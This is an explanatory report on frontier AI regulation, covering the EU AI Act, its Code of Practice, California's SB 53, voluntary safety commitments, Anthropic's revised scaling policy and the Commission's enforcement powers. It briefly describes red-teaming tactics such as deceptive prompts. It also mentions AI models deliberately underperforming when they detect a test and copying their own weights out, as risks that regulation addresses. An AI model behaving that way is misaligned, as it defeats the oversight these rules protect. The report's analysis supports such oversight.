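# Binding Rules, Penalties and Certified Red-Teaming for Frontier AI in the EU and the US

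## What makes a safety rule binding?

Frontier developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and a few others) train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Until 2025, most of what they did to keep those models from causing serious harm was voluntary. Some of it is now required by law, and the punishable violations are mostly lapses of procedure, such as skipping a test, withholding a report or departing from a published plan. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can fine the provider of a very capable model for neglecting duties such as adversarial testing. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework describing how they assess and limit severe risks. A developer that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation. New York has enacted a similar law, the RAISE Act, which does not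 yet apply.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that it is legally unclear what would count as a violation in California. A statutory rule can still bind loosely if the company chose its terms or if no outsider can see whether the company kept them. How tightly a rule binds depends on what kind of check it requires and what kind of obligation backs that check.

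### Tests, audits and certificates

A model evaluation is any structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. Red-teaming is an evaluation in which testers try to make the model fail or cause harm. The practice comes from cybersecurity, according to an article published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Red-teaming a language model often means writing manipulative prompts, for instance by pretending to have a harmless purpose or overwhelming the model with complex material. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI defined red-teaming as an organised search for an AI system's weak points. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the definition is still useful.

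A hypothetical company, Marlow, wants to know whether its new model would help an amateur make a nerve agent. Marlow's own staff spend two weeks trying to extract a recipe and fail. Marlow then pays a security firm to try, and the firm also fails. Finally, a laboratory whose chemists and methods have passed an examination by a public body tries and fails too.

The model behaved the same way every time, and all three exercises were red-teaming. What changed is how much reason a stranger has to believe the result. Marlow's staff may own shares in the company. The security firm would like Marlow to hire it again, and nobody outside the contract knows whether its people understand chemistry. The laboratory has accreditation, a formal statement that a body is competent to test, inspect or certify others. (Accreditation does not by itself make the laboratory independent. It may want repeat business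 as well, unless the accrediting body has rules about that.)

If the laboratory signs a statement that the model meets a published standard, that statement is a certification. The standard might be that the model gives no useful help on a fixed list of chemical-weapons tasks. People and organisations can also hold certificates. An individual red-teamer, for example, could earn one by passing an exam. Every certificate must refer to a standard, and without one the laboratory has only a test result.

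An audit may not involve testing the model at all. The auditor reads the logs and reports whether Marlow did the two weeks of chemical-weapons testing that its framework promises before each release. If the framework had promised only one afternoon of testing, one afternoon would be enough to pass. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a proposal for federal law from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), addresses this problem by separating compliance (does the developer follow its framework?) from adequacy (is the framework good enough?). ARI would eventually let accredited private firms share the compliance work, but would never let the government delegate the judgement of adequacy. The distinction is useful whether or not one accepts the proposal, because a law can require one check without the other.

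### From a promise to a permit

Obligations run from a private word to a requirement of permission. The same invented company can stand at each point.

| Obligation | Marlow's position | Consequence of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Private promise | Marlow tells a ministry that it will share the model before release | Embarrassment, if anyone finds out |
| Published promise | Marlow puts the promise on its website | Bad press, and possibly a legal case for deceiving customers |
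| Duty to disclose | A statute obliges Marlow to publish its framework or its test results | A penalty for silence or false statements |
| Duty to test | A statute obliges Marlow to red-team the model | A penalty for not testing, even if the model turns out harmless |
| Duty to accept an outside test | Marlow must open the model to a tester it does not employ | A penalty for refusing access |
| Duty to obtain approval | Marlow may not release the model until a regulator agrees | The release itself is unlawful |

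A company that publishes a safety promise can face legal consequences for it even where no AI statute exists. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, can act against deceptive practices in commerce, and a company that advertises safety tests it never ran has arguably deceived its customers. This approach works much better against false statements of fact than against statements of intention, because a company can sincerely intend something in 2023 and drop it in 2026. If the promise is only to test "as appropriate", a court would find it even harder to establish that the company broke it.

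Disclosure laws share part of that weakness. Under SB 53, a developer must publish a framework but largely chooses what it commits to, so how much the fine can enforce depends on how the developer words that document. Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%; the median was 18%. Most companies used phrases like "may consider" about significant actions such as pausing development, and all scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate.

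The scores are measured against criteria from industries with decades of practice, and they reflect what companies wrote down, which may differ from what they do. Enforcement, though, depends on what they wrote. The study also shows that the vagueness is partly a choice, since a company that adopted the best practice found among its peers would score 54%. Fining companies for breaking their own frameworks might make things worse by giving them a reason to commit to less, though this is a guess about incentives. Stelling and colleagues found revisions that made commitments weaker or less specific without clear justification, but they do not attribute these to the threat of fines.

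A duty to test requires a company to look for dangers in its model, but leaves the company to assess its own work. Requiring an outside tester addresses that, though it means finding someone competent and giving them access to a closely guarded model. Requiring approval before release goes furthest because the company must show that its product is acceptable before selling it, as a drug maker must persuade the regulator before selling a new drug. Under the weaker obligations, an AI developer may release its model, and the authorities have to find any breach afterwards.

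### The voluntary commitments of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 the Biden administration announced promises by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. In the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies committed to internal and external red-teaming of all major public releases within scope, drawing on independent domain experts. They also promised to publish their safety evaluations and the results of adversarial testing.

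The first seven signatories' promises about particular models covered only models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", so a company could release a slightly weaker model without the promises applying to it. The commitments also gave nobody the job of checking compliance. *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023), an Associated Press report carried by PBS, pointed out this gap on the day of the announcement. The White House called the commitments "only a first step" towards binding obligations.

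*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators drawn from the eight commitments, using public evidence up to the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI at 83% and Apple at 13%. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had public evidence of red-teaming that covered all the risk areas in the pledge. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights, the files that make up a trained model.

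A zero here means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. The companies had promised to supply such evidence only in the commitment on public reporting, so some may have kept their word without publicly showing it. Two of the researchers scored every item separately using a rubric and agreed about three-quarters of the time before discussion. They attributed much of the disagreement to the pledges' vague wording, which would also make it hard for a regulator to judge whether a company had kept its promises.

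At first, developers also largely failed to keep their promises of access for outside testers. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, four major developers agreed to open their systems to testing before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) cites a Politico report that three of them had not given the UK's AI Safety Institute that access by late April 2024.

The next promises came in May 2024, when the UK and South Korea announced that sixteen companies had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Four more signed later. The companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the following summit, in France, and to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

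The Seoul text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), leaves outside testing largely to companies' discretion. Companies should consider results from external evaluations "as appropriate" and explain "how, if at all" outsiders take part in assessing risk. A company could use no outside evaluators, say so, and still claim to have complied. By November 2025, eight of the twenty signatories had still not published their promised frameworks, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

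The best-documented dispute over a breach concerns Google. On 25 March 2025, the company released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report, describing the model as ahead of its rivals on industry benchmarks. TIME reported that August that Google published a short model card, which describes a model and its testing, 22 days after the release, and details of specific evaluations only on 28 April. Google's head of product for Gemini had explained that the release was "experimental", but days before she said so, Google had offered the model to all of its free users.

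Sixty British parliamentarians then signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI (2025), accusing Google of a breach of trust. Google replied that it was fulfilling its commitments and that the UK's institute, by then renamed the AI Security Institute, had tested the model. But it told TIME that it had shared the model with the institute only after release.

Google's defence is better than it first looks because the commitments leave key terms open. They set no deadline for reporting on a model, do not define "deploying" one, and require outside testing only "as appropriate". The signatories of the letter therefore had to ask Google to define deployment, set a fixed timetable for reports and name the testers. Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, reports no penalty, and the Seoul text names no body that could have imposed one.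 She also notes that OpenAI declined to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model". That reading was at least arguable, given how both sets of commitments define their scope.

### Anthropic withdraws its pause pledge

Anthropic's promise was clearer than Google's, and the question was whether it would last. In September 2023 the company published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first safety framework of its kind. The policy required Anthropic to have a matching set of safeguards in place if a model reached a given level of dangerous capability. If its models' capabilities outpaced its safeguards, the company had to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", in the original wording quoted by PC Gamer. The pledge applied regardless of what competitors did.

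Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped it. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. First, its capability thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests could not show that the risk was high either. Slower laboratory studies finished after more powerful models had arrived. Second, political priorities had shifted towards competitiveness and growth, and the government action that Anthropic had hoped its thresholds would prompt had not come. Third, some of the safeguards required at later levels looked unachievable for one company. Anthropic cited a report in which the research organisation RAND judged security against the most capable state attackers "currently not possible".

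Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If one pauses while the rest continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the one that paused falls behind the frontier and can no longer do useful safety research. The argument has force, but it would excuse almost any company from almost any promise that would put it at a competitive disadvantage. Anthropic also withdrew its pledge to pause before facing this situation, which it conceded "has not yet arisen".

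Anthropic still promises to delay development in two cases. The first is when it has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model (roughly, one able to compress two years of recent AI progress into one) and clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. The second is when it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make a strong case for safety, in which case it will delay if necessary to match them. Both cases depend on knowing what competitors are doing in private, and Anthropic admits that it will often lack this information. Neither case covers a close race with a competitor that is careless about safety.

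By Anthropic's own account, the old policy pushed the company to build better filters against chemical and biological misuse and to activate a stricter tier of safeguards in May 2025. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, reports that eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, and that these became a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the EU. This spread to other companies and into law is a matter of public record, and is probably the most that a voluntary commitment has achieved in this field.

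*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by an Anthropic employee, says the company had always been free to revise its safety policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones, though readers easily got the impression that the policy was firmer. Under version 3.0 of the policy, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting a trust that has a role in the company's governance. Anthropic must publish the new text by the day it takes effect, so outsiders learn if the policy has been weakened but have no vote on the change.

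The new version does add outside scrutiny. Anthropic will publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. Independent experts must review a report if it covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out significant information. Anthropic decides whether those two conditions are met and chooses the experts, who must have no financial interest in the company. About once a year, it will also commission a third party to check whether it followed its own main procedures. This compliance audit does not assess whether the outcomes were safe, so Marlow could pass one like it with an afternoon's testing.

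Anthropic handles its legal duties separately from its voluntary policy, through public documents that include a Frontier Compliance Framework. Its board can still vote to rewrite the voluntary policy, but where a statute requires a framework, the board cannot remove that requirement.

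## What does EU law require of frontier developers?

Article 55 of the AI Act, which sets the main duties for the most capable AI models, is only a few paragraphs long and contains no deadlines in days. Most of the detail is in the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that the European Commission published in July 2025. Companies can sign it and then use it to show that they comply with the Act. The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out rules on outside testers, their access and how quickly a company must report an incident. The Act applies whether or not a company signs the Code, so it matters which of the two a requirement comes from.

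### Which models the Act covers

The Act's rules on general-purpose AI models apply to companies that place on the EU market a model that can competently perform a wide range of tasks. The Commission's guidelines use at least 10^23 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) in training as a rough indicator of such a model, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). Providers must keep technical documentation, give information about the model to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers based outside the EU must also appoint a representative there (Hogan Lovells, *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models*, 2024).

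General-purpose AI models with systemic risk face heavier duties. *Article 51*, in the European Commission's official text as amended in July 2026, presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities", and so belongs in this category, once its training has used more than 10^25 operations. A cluster of chips performing 4 × 10^18 useful operations a second would pass that threshold in about 29 days.

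Training compute is a crude measure of danger, and the presumption of systemic risk can be wrong in either direction. A provider whose model is above the threshold may argue that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can reject the argument if the evidence is weak. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria such as the number of parameters and the size of the training data, listed in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex XIII*. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. The Commission may also change the threshold as technology develops.

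Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that its model will reach it. Providers usually learn this in advance because, as Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* explains, developers allocate their compute before a large training run begins. A company can therefore owe the notice before training starts. Releasing the model's weights openly does not remove the Act's documentation duties, because the open-source exemption from those duties does not cover models with systemic risk.

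All these duties have applied since 2 August 2025 to models that reached the market on or after that date. The Commission's powers to investigate and fine providers began on 2 August 2026, a date left unchanged by the Omnibus, the 2026 regulation amending the Act, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Providers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, so some older models are still outside the regime in December 2026.

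### The four duties in Article 55

The provider of a model with systemic risk must evaluate it, assess and mitigate its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks. Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* reproduces the amended wording.

The evaluation must use "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art" and include adversarial testing, the Act's term for red-teaming. The provider must also document this testing, so Marlow, the invented developer from the previous section, could red-team its model thoroughly and still breach Article 55 by keeping no record. The article does not specify when the testing must happen, although recital 114 refers in particular to evaluations before a model's first release.

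The duty to assess and mitigate systemic risk is broader, covering risks from a model's development, release and use. A systemic risk is one specific to the most advanced capabilities, with effects on the EU market large enough to spread through the many products built on a model. It may harm public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* notes that the Act excludes research and prototype models before they reach the market, so it is an open question whether the duty applies to a model still in testing.

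The provider must report serious incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay" to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. It must also ensure an "adequate" level of cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure.

Words like "adequate" and "state of the art" keep the law from going out of date as models improve. They also leave developers unsure what would satisfy the Commission, which is largely why companies might want a code to follow.

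### Does the Act require outside testers?

Article 55 makes the provider responsible for testing but does not specify who carries out the tests. A company has performed an evaluation in the ordinary sense of the word whether it uses its own staff or pays a laboratory.

The recitals, the introductory paragraphs that explain an EU law's aims, can help a court interpret an article but cannot create a duty on their own. According to the European Commission's *Recital 114*, providers should conduct adversarial testing "as appropriate, through internal or independent external testing", so external testing is one of two options. Annex XI lists the minimum contents of the technical documentation that Article 53 requires, including information on testing and evaluation results, but does not make external testing mandatory.

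Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described the law differently in November 2026. She told journalists in Lisbon that the AI Act obliges a company with a very capable model to use external experts to test it. ECO reported her remarks in Portuguese in *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*.

Taken literally, this is wrong, but there is a reasonable argument behind it. Article 55 requires evaluations that reflect the state of the art. If the state of the art includes independent testing, a company relying only on its own staff could fall short, even though the article doesn't mention outside testers. The Commission could cite the Code as evidence of good practice, because the Commission and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, have confirmed that the Code is adequate. It could also argue that only independent testing is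 "appropriate" for the most dangerous models.

The Commission might eventually win a case on that reading, but its own guidance makes the argument harder. In its questions and answers on the Code, updated in July 2026, it states that the Code "does not impose obligations" and does not extend existing ones. The Code can describe one sufficient way to comply without making it the only way, so a defender of Virkkunen could not infer from this statement that the Code's rule on outside testers is already in the Act. The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large-scale models* also described outside testing as a new feature when the first draft of the Code appeared.

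Outside testing is therefore best understood as a commitment that companies make by signing the Code. To fine a signatory that skipped it, the Commission would probably still have to show a breach of Article 55 itself.

### What signatories agree to do

A signatory first writes a safety framework. For each main risk, it sets measurable tiers based on the model's capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. It describes the safeguards each tier would require and estimates when it will have a model beyond the highest tier reached so far. The company must finalise the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before release. It must send the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of finalising it.

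At least once a year after release, the company reviews whether the framework is adequate and whether the company has followed it. The review covers both questions that ARI wanted to separate, but the company assesses itself on each.

Before release, the signatory has to assess four specified risks, along with any others it identifies:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks
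- loss of human control over a model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of many people or of important decision-makers

For each risk, the company works out how harm could occur, tests the model, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. The tests must include open-ended exploration as well as fixed tasks. Testers must try to draw out as much capability as a realistic attacker could and guard against the model deliberately underperforming when it detects a test. The company then decides whether the risk is acceptable, allowing a safety margin. If not, it must add safeguards, repeat the assessment and, if necessary, restrict or withhold the model.

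Samwald and colleagues let the company set and apply its own criteria for acceptable risk, but it has to justify in writing both the criteria and how it applies them. The company puts this justification in a model report, along with the conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. The report also contains all relevant evaluation results and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that the AI Office can see some of what the testers saw.

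A company must normally give the AI Office this report by the time it puts the model on the market. If the office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company can send the full version up to 15 business days later, provided that it sends an interim report without delay. The office does not have to approve either version, so the public might be using the model before any official has read the full case for its safety.

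The Code's security requirements are more concrete than the Act's, which call for "adequate" protection. A signatory must protect its model at least against insiders and against outside groups without state backing. The Code describes such a group as roughly ten experienced professionals with several months and a budget of up to €1 million. The most capable state attackers far exceed this level.

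### The rule on outside evaluators

In addition to its own testing, a signatory must have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test the model for each systemic risk. Evaluators need significant expertise in the risk, experience evaluating models, suitable information security, and an agreement to protect any commercial secrets they need to see. The rule includes no exam, licence or accrediting body. The signatory judges the evaluators' qualifications and explains its choice in the model report.

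Evaluators count as independent if they have no financial, operational or management dependence on the company and reach their conclusions free from its control. This plainly excludes a subsidiary. It is less clear whether it excludes the security firm that Marlow hired in the previous section, which was hoping for more work. A single fee probably does not make a firm dependent, but a firm that gets most of its income from one developer would struggle to claim independence.

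The evaluators must get adequate access, information, time and computing resources. Where appropriate, access includes the model's internal activations, its raw output scores and its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering). It also includes the version with the fewest safeguards. Without that version, testers may learn how well the model refuses dangerous requests but little about what it could do if someone got past the refusals. The Code gives at least 20 business days as an example of enough time for most risks and methods, so a developer could still argue that less time is enough.

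Under one of two exceptions, a signatory can go without outside evaluators if it looked early for qualified ones, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and failed to appoint any. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This exception is sensible while few organisations can do the work, but it could reward a half-hearted search.

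The other exception covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model for the risk in question. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor differences that do not materially increase the risk. It must also create no materially different scenario for harm and have no known feature that would materially increase the risk. The reference model must normally have gone through the full assessment, but a model released before the Code's publication can also qualify if there are no reasonable grounds to believe its risks are unacceptable.

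In practice this mostly helps smaller models. A speaker in *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, imagines Anthropic releasing its Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models together. If the company shows that Opus, the most capable, is safe and applies similar safeguards to the other two, it has little more to do for them. A model that advances the frontier would have difficulty qualifying.

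After release, the company must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable public version and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is similarly safe or safer. The company may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the Code's conditions, and it normally cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

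### Deadlines for reporting incidents

The Code also sets specific deadlines for "without undue delay". The deadlines below run from the day the company becomes aware that its model was involved, directly or indirectly.

| Result of the incident | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights or a model copying its own weights out | 5 days |
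| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

A company must report an incident even if it only has a reasonable suspicion that its model caused the harm. The first report covers the basic facts and the company's response, and an analysis of the root cause can follow. The company must then send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. Because the time limit for reporting starts when the company becomes aware of the incident, a company that monitors its model badly may get more time to report, although it would risk breaking its separate promise to monitor the model after release.

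### Who has signed

By September 2026, 21 companies had signed the whole Code, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. They include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The others are AI Studio Delta, Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Cohere, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, IBM, LINAGORA, Open Hippo, Pleias, ServiceNow and WRITER. Kroet (2025) reported about 26 signatories in August 2025, and it is unclear why the number has fallen. The safety chapter matters only to the few companies whose models carry systemic risk.

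xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused to sign any of the Code, and it had still not signed by late July 2026, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). TechInformed reports that Meta had complained that the Code was too restrictive and put Europe "down the wrong path", and that xAI criticised the parts it rejected for "overreach". The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are also missing from the September list.

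A company that does not sign the Code must still meet every duty in Article 55. It must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance", or follow a European harmonised standard once one covers those duties. Following such a standard would give the company a presumption of compliance, which is a stronger legal benefit than the Code offers. The Code is only a way to demonstrate compliance, and it acknowledges that following it is not conclusive evidence.

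Refusing to sign therefore leaves Meta freer to choose its methods but less sure that they comply. It could argue that a strong internal red team meets Article 55 without outside testers. That argument would fail if Virkkunen's account of the law were right.

### One model from planning to release

Suppose Marlow has signed the Code and plans a new model. On 11 January 2027 it reserves enough compute for a training run of 3 × 10^25 operations, which will take about 87 days at the speed used earlier. Suppose also that Marlow notifies the Commission on the last permitted day. The table does not account for public holidays.

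| Date in 2027 | Event or deadline | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 11 January | Marlow learns that the model will cross the threshold | Article 52 |
| 25 January | Last day to notify the Commission | Article 52 |
| 1 February | Training begins | Marlow's plan |
| 22 February | Last day to finalise the safety framework | Code |
| 1 March | Last day to send the framework to the AI Office; Marlow opens a 20-day call for outside evaluators | Code |
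| 2 March | Training passes 10^25 operations | Article 51 |
| 29 April | Training ends | Marlow's plan |
| 3 to 28 May | Marlow's staff and the outside evaluators test the finished model | Article 55 for the testing; Code for the outsiders |
| 14 June | Release, with the model report due at the AI Office | Code |
| 5 July | Last day for the full report, if the AI Office has accepted an interim one | Code |
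| 14 December | Updated report due, if the model is still among Marlow's most capable and has changed | Code |

If Marlow learned on 9 September that criminals had used the model in a serious cybersecurity breach, its first report would be due by 14 September.

If Marlow had not signed, it would still have to notify the Commission by 25 January, test the model and document its red-teaming, manage the risks, secure the model and report the September breach without undue delay. It could set its own schedule for the framework and the model report and try to do without outside evaluators, but it would then have to persuade the Commission that its alternative measures were adequate.

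## How can the Commission investigate and fine a developer?

If Marlow failed to persuade the Commission, the Commission could demand documents, test Marlow's model, order Marlow to change or withdraw it, and impose a fine. Article 88 of the *EU AI Act* gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce the duties of general-purpose AI model providers and requires it to entrust the work to the AI Office. National authorities can ask the Commission to act.

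### What can start an investigation

The Commission can open an investigation on its own initiative or in response to a complaint from a company that builds products on someone else's model. Article 89(2) gives such companies the right to complain, according to a law firm's guide on Mondaq.

A third route is a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts that advises the AI Office. Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel can issue an alert if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. A simple majority of the members must agree, according to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025). The alert must set out the facts and the panel's reasons, but the Commission may decide not to follow it up.

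The panel cannot demand documents from a developer. If it needs some for its work, it has to ask the Commission to request them.

### Must a developer answer a request for information?

Under *Article 91*, the European Commission can request the documentation that a provider must keep and any other information it needs to assess compliance. For example, Marlow might have to hand over its red-teaming records. The request must state its legal basis, its purpose and a deadline. Before sending one, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider, where they can try to settle matters informally.

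A company can ignore a "simple" request only when it concerns an AI system, such as a chatbot, that the AI Office supervises. Accounts of the Act differ on this point, but the rule is in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 75a AI Act Supervisory and enforcement powers of the AI Office*, which the Omnibus added in July 2026. Requests about a model fall under Article 91. That article has no voluntary category, and the provider "shall supply the information requested".

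| Type of request | Must the company answer? | What the Commission or AI Office can punish |
|---|---|---|
| About a model (Article 91) | Yes | Failing to answer, or giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information |
| About an AI system, by simple request | No | Giving incorrect or misleading information |
| About an AI system, by formal decision | Yes | Failing to answer, or giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information |

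Sources also disagree about the maximum fine. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) puts it at 1% of turnover or €7.5 million for ignoring an information request or refusing access to a model. The European Commission's *Article 101* applies a single cap of 3% of turnover or €15 million to both of these failures and to breaches of the Act's main duties. The lower figures match those that Mondaq gives for misleading answers about AI systems, which may explain the mistake. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million under Article 101, compared with €200 million under Christoph's figures.

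The Commission can fine a provider for a wrong answer only if it finds that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. If Marlow checked its records carefully and still made an error, it would have a defence.

### Testing the model

*Article 92*, in the European Commission's official text, lets the AI Office evaluate a model on two grounds, after consulting the AI Board. It can check whether the provider has complied with the Act, but only if the documents it obtained under Article 91 are insufficient. It can also investigate systemic risks at EU level, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel. For systemic risks, the AI Office does not have to request documents first, so it could start testing quickly in an emergency.

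The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the details. It entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission can demand access to a model's source code, its weights and the infrastructure that hosts it. It can also ask to inspect and modify the system's state while testers interact with it, and ask for every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The developer must remove technical constraints that would materially impede the evaluation.

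The Commission can require the developer to stop logging the evaluators' activity where necessary to protect the evaluation. Otherwise Marlow could read the test questions as they arrived and adjust its model to pass. As written, these powers go well beyond the access provided for outside evaluators in the Code of Practice.

### Who can evaluate a model for the Commission?

The AI Office can use its own staff, or the Commission can appoint independent experts. Experts must meet the Act's criteria for scientific panel members (Article 68): expertise in AI, independence from AI providers, and the ability to work diligently, accurately and objectively. Neither the Act nor the implementing regulation requires them to pass an exam or hold a certificate or accreditation, but the Commission can set more specific criteria when it invites applications.

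To assess an expert's independence, the European Commission must consider whether the expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a provider, and whether the expert has evaluated models for the Commission before. It must also look at the expert's contracts with the developer under investigation, or with any other provider, over at least the previous 12 months. Each expert declares their interests, promises confidentiality and must have access to suitable information security.

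None of these connections automatically disqualifies an expert, but the security firm that Marlow paid to test its model would have to explain a recent contract, and so would a firm that had tested only a competitor's model. Because developers are the main customers for such tests, this could exclude many of the people with the most practical experience, and a strict ban might leave the Commission with almost nobody to appoint.

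The Commission normally chooses experts through an open call and can keep a standing list of them. It can also appoint members of the scientific panel directly or use the EU's ordinary procurement procedure. A developer may object to an expert, but the Commission can dismiss the expert on that basis only if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert fails the criteria.

### Orders to change or withdraw a model

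The European Commission's *Article 93* is titled "Power to request measures", but a provider that ignores such a request can be fined, so these requests work much like orders. The Commission can require:

- steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and the appointment of an EU representative
- measures to reduce a risk, if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk at EU level
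- restrictions on a model's availability, or its withdrawal or recall

The list does not include orders to comply with Article 55, which requires red-teaming. If Marlow skipped its red-teaming, the Commission could fine it for breaking the Act but would have no express power to order the missing tests. The Commission could try to get the same result by running its own evaluation of the model, or by threatening to restrict the model until Marlow tested it. The power to restrict a model is worded broadly, and the Commission need only show that using it is "necessary and appropriate".

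A developer may be able to avoid an order by offering a remedy. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers commitments in a structured dialogue to reduce that risk, the Commission can make them binding and end the matter. Under the implementing regulation, it can reopen proceedings if the provider breaks them.

The implementing regulation also lets the Commission take urgent interim measures before formal proceedings begin, including keeping a model off the market. The Commission must find prima facie (at first sight) that the developer broke the Act, and there must be a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest. A developer might challenge this power in court because the Commission adopted the regulation under provisions that authorise detailed rules for evaluations and for fining procedure, and neither mentions interim bans. The Commission could answer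 that Article 93 already lets it restrict a model, but Article 101 lists disobeying an Article 93 measure as grounds for a fine and does not mention interim measures.

### The developer's right to respond

Before fining a company, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to respond. The written response can be up to 50 pages long, not counting annexes of evidence.

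Once the company has the findings, it can see every document they mention, with confidential passages removed. A few named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can normally see the rest of the file without redactions, but may not pass it on to the company that hired them. Neither the company nor these outsiders can see the Commission's internal documents. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* adds the procedural rights that businesses have under the EU's 2019 regulation on market surveillance, which governs how authorities check products on sale.

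The Commission can impose a fine within five years of the conduct, or of the day the conduct stopped if it was continuous. Each investigative step restarts the five-year period, up to a total of ten years plus any time spent in court. If Marlow gave a misleading answer in October 2027, the Commission would normally have until October 2032 to fine it. A further request about the same conduct in October 2030 would extend the deadline to October 2035, and later steps could extend it to October 2037.

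### How large can the fine be?

The maximum under Article 101 is 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher:

$$\text{maximum fine} = \max(0.03 \times \text{annual turnover},\ €15\text{ million})$$

Suppose Marlow has a turnover of €20 billion. Its cap is 3% of that, €600 million, because this is more than €15 million. Tarn, a smaller invented developer, has a turnover of €100 million. Three per cent of that is €3 million, so the fixed amount applies and Tarn's cap is €15 million, or 15% of its turnover.

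The two limits are equal at a turnover of €500 million, because 3% of that is €15 million. Below that, the maximum fine stays at €15 million, so it is a larger share of turnover for smaller companies. A start-up with no revenue could still be fined €15 million.

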